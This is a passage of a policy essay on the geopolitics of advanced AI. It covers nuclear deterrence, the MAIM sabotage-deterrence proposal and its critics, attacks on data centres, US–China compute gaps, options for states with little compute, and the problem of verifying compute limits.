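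That argument assumes that AGI would make nuclear retaliation impossible, and experts disagree about this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a near-perfect missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if the AI far exceeded human ability. The difficulty of covering an ocean with sensors supports his argument. If nuclear deterrence holds, a country that is behind in AI could still lose a lot of influence, but its survival would not depend on its rival's restraint.

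Rendall and colleagues point out that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to fire in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and both expect to win a war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage would deter any state from seeking dominance through AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In their account, a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) would first sabotage the project covertly. If that failed, it would turn to open cyberattacks and eventually to strikes on data centres.

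The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) alludes to mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, while nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has become less reassuring since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Also, unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

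#### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state can time its sabotage only if it knows how advanced its rival's AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials for this reason. A state could also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, for example, American analysts might conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence.

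False alarms are a serious problem when the danger is rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and that intelligence analysts judge correctly 90% of the time in either case. When they raise the alarm, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 32\%$$

An attacker who acted on that alarm would be wrong two times in three. Since 32% is below the 60% threshold in the first row of the table, waiting for more evidence is the better choice. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the chance to 81%. But a government that expected a breakthrough within days might not wait for one.

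Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections.

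#### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold for sabotage at fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI objects that developers approach this point gradually, so a rival can never tell exactly when they crossed it. Anthropic's pace of progress has about doubled, probably because of AI, and no government has treated this as a reason for sabotage. General improvements in models' programming ability also make them better at AI research, so a ban on automated research could cover much ordinary development.

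Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. States could also tell each other what alarms them, and use small acts of sabotage as warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for these talks and warnings.

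The comparison with infrastructure supports the argument only partly. Nobody has said how large a power grid failure would bring retaliation, but everyone notices when a grid fails. A laboratory can hand over its research to AI without any change visible from outside.

#### Can sabotage stop a project?

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined developer. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can restore a saved copy if someone tampers with it. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's author attended, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress.

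Physical attacks have a similar weakness because the United States has so many chips, about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If an attack destroyed 95% of them, the remaining 750,000 could still perform 10^26 operations in about four days, provided they could work together. That is enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The attack would do far more damage to the country's capacity to run experiments and AI agents. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could spread its chips over many sites, bury them, or rebuild after an attack.

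Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects highly vulnerable. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best hardware for months or years. A developer could protect itself better, but doing so would take money and time away from its research.

The threat of sabotage might not be enough to deter a state from pursuing an AI project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argues that halting a project is about as bad for a state as losing it to sabotage, since the state ends up without it either way. A state might therefore decide that it has little to lose by trying. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something else that it values, which would bring the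 two countries closer to war.

#### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney point out. Chinese leaders might therefore decide that sabotage is more dangerous than an American lead. Better security could also make a conflict more violent. If AI projects became immune to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

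In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who also work at MIRI, write that this kind of deterrence requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. They rate the risk of war under such an arrangement as high.

There is a stronger case that states will try to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects than that this would keep the peace. Great powers already spy on and hack each other routinely, and a government can do both without being certain about superintelligence. For a standoff to be stable, both governments would have to recognise danger at about the same point and stop before retaliation escalated out of control.

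### Data centres and chip factories as targets

Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Middle East at the start of the 2026 war. According to Ma, David Deptula, a retired American general who wants more data centres built, sees the attacks as proof that data centres are an extension of national power. The attacks show that a state with very little AI compute can still attack a rival's with ordinary weapons.

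How much such an attack weakens a country depends on how concentrated its compute is. A cloud company can move a customer's work to another site if it has copies of the data and spare machines, though spare AI chips were scarce in 2026, but it cannot quickly replace a site that holds a large share of the total. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi, across the Gulf from Iran, could hold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, almost a third of what the United States had at the end of 2025. American companies that build abroad because they cannot get enough electricity at home may therefore gain compute that is harder to defend.

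A war over Taiwan would threaten the supply of new chips, because factories there make most of Nvidia's processors and package almost all advanced AI chips. A shutdown would hurt China too, since its companies still rely heavily on Nvidia chips.

A shutdown would also change the compute gap only slowly, because existing chips would keep working. If the United States has about 33 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China about 2.9 million, the ratio is a little over 11 to 1. If the United States then received no new chips for a year while Huawei, whose chips are made in mainland China, matched its 2026 output, the ratio would fall to about 9 to 1. Blockading Taiwan would thus be a slow and extremely dangerous way for China to catch up. The lost growth would hurt the United States more than the narrower gap.

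Taiwan's role in chip supply could still affect a decision to attack it. A government that already considered an American lead intolerable, and wanted a war for other reasons, might count the interruption of chip supplies as an added benefit. As the United States and China build more of their own chip factories, an interruption would hurt both of them less, and both would have less reason to avoid a war there.

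### States with little compute

Countries other than the United States and China have together received about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022, and American companies own some of that. Most governments therefore depend on foreign models, foreign data centres or both.

The United States showed in June 2026 that it can interrupt other countries' access to AI models. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A presidential order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Any foreign hospital or ministry that relied on the withdrawn models lost them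 for 19 days, and its own government could do nothing about it.

A country can reduce the risk of losing access to foreign AI by running an open-weight model on hardware at home. Nobody abroad can withdraw a model the country has already downloaded, and the best open-weight models are about four months behind the closed ones. A government that wanted 10,000 AI agents for essential work, each with the equivalent of one H100, would need about 11 megawatts of electricity. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $300 million, and the building and staff would add to that. Many middle-income countries could afford this, but they would still need foreign chips to replace old ones and foreign developers to keep publishing good models.

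Training a leading model independently is far harder, but countries can gain by pooling their chips. Ten countries with 50,000 H100s each could together complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six days, while one alone would need almost two months. They would also need money for experiments and for engineers whom American companies pay extremely well. The European Union has announced plans for up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If all the chips were B300s, the five would hold about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

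Pooling compute also creates a political risk, because the country that hosts the shared data centre could seize it or cut off its partners in a crisis. Several smaller sites in different countries would reduce this risk and would be good enough for running models, but they would make training slower. Members would also have to agree beforehand whose work comes first when everybody needs the machines at once.

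A country can instead align with a supplier, as the United Arab Emirates has done. It gets better technology sooner but has to accept the supplier's conditions, which can change, as they did in November 2026 with new American licence requirements for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. China can offer good open-weight models but cannot yet supply chips on the same scale. The 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year that the Emirates hope to import could have more processing power than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

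Most small states are probably better off renting the best foreign models for ordinary work and keeping enough hardware at home to run essential services. A few countries can bargain for more because the large powers need something from them. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korean companies make much of the world's high-speed memory. Such countries could ask for guaranteed access to compute in return for cooperating on export controls.

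### Does a lead make restraint easier?

A country far ahead can slow down without immediately falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses this argument to call for slower development in the United States while export controls hold back its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Anthropic would benefit commercially from measures that slow its Chinese competitors.

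Each such wait would use up two to three months of the American lead if China did not slow down as well. Chinese models are four to nine months behind, so the United States could wait between one and four times before its lead was gone. The lead may shrink less than this, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy during a delay. But if Chinese developers did not pause too, the wait would protect only against risks from American models.

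China's public position makes it hard to combine an agreement with export controls. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, China said that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, and it opposed technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. These statements do not show what China would accept in private, and its developers are among the fastest in the world. But Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke a race by trying to win one.

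#### Why the other side might refuse

A wider lead makes restraint less risky for the leader but can make an agreement less attractive to its rival. An agreement that froze both sides at their present compute would leave China with about a tenth of the American total. The history of nuclear weapons suggests a state in this position may refuse. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

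A weaker state can accept an unequal limit if it expects to fall further behind without one, though it may leave the agreement when its prospects improve. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each, partly because it could not afford to compete with American shipyards. It abandoned the naval treaties in the 1930s. Forecasts of the compute gap in 2030 range from 3 to 1 to 17 to 1. The Chinese government would have little reason to freeze the gap at 10 to 1 if it expected a gap of 3 to 1, but it might have reason to do so if it expected 17 to 1.

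The weaker side also has to believe that the leading state won't abuse its advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why this is difficult. Breaking a promise may do the leading state little harm once AI has made it much richer and stronger, even if breaking it today would do serious harm. Its government can also change, and one that means well now may not once it has overwhelming power. Statements by private companies help little if the rival doesn't distinguish the companies from the state. Chinese military researchers, for example, repeatedly treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power.

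Partial reassurance could prevent an attack. In the abrupt case from the table, suppose a trailing state sees an 80% chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. If the trailing state is sure the leader would use that advantage to threaten its survival, attacking prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 but causes a loss of 30. If it puts the chance of such use at 60%, attacking prevents an expected loss of only 24, so waiting is better. Patell and Guest make the same point without numbers. Rivals will in any case be uncertain about what AI can do and what the leader wants, so the leader may only need to reduce their fear somewhat.

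A state can also make itself harder to dominate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI progresses. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the same example, measures that cut the possible loss from 100 to 50 would make an attack pointless at any value of q. The advantage of resilience is that neither side has to trust the other. But a rival could mistake some defences, such as a much better missile shield, for preparations to attack.

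### Can anyone count compute well enough to verify an agreement?

MIRI would shift the limits on AI from automated research to chip factories and large concentrations of compute, because outsiders can monitor these more easily. How well this works depends on what the agreement forbids.

Existing stocks of chips are difficult to count. Estimates of smuggling alone are so uncertain that China could have a million uncounted H100-equivalents. A million H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three days, one of 10^27 in a month, and one of 10^28 in almost ten months. Checking a ban on runs above 10^26 operations by counting chips would therefore be nearly impossible, while a ban on runs above 10^28 would give inspectors much longer to notice a violation.

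A million H100s in one place would draw more than a gigawatt of electricity, which would be hard to hide from satellites. A country could scatter the chips among ordinary data centres, but training would then be slower and more people would know about it. New chips are easier to count because they come from a few factories, so an agreement could limit production more reliably than it could account for chips already made.

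Counting chips does not reveal what they are used for. The same data centre can run AI models for customers in the morning and automated AI research in the afternoon. Inspectors enforcing a limit on that research would need access to the buildings or to records from the chips. Hendrycks and Khoja point to early work on chips that can prove their location and on inspections that use AI. But Barnett and Scher list how to monitor known compute among the questions researchers have to answer before governments could enforce a halt.

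Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, then two years from now a run of 10^26 operations will achieve what takes 10^28 today, and a million hidden chips could complete it in three days instead of ten months. If efficiency only doubles each year, the same change takes almost seven years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and their estimate of how fast to lower it could be off by a factor of several.
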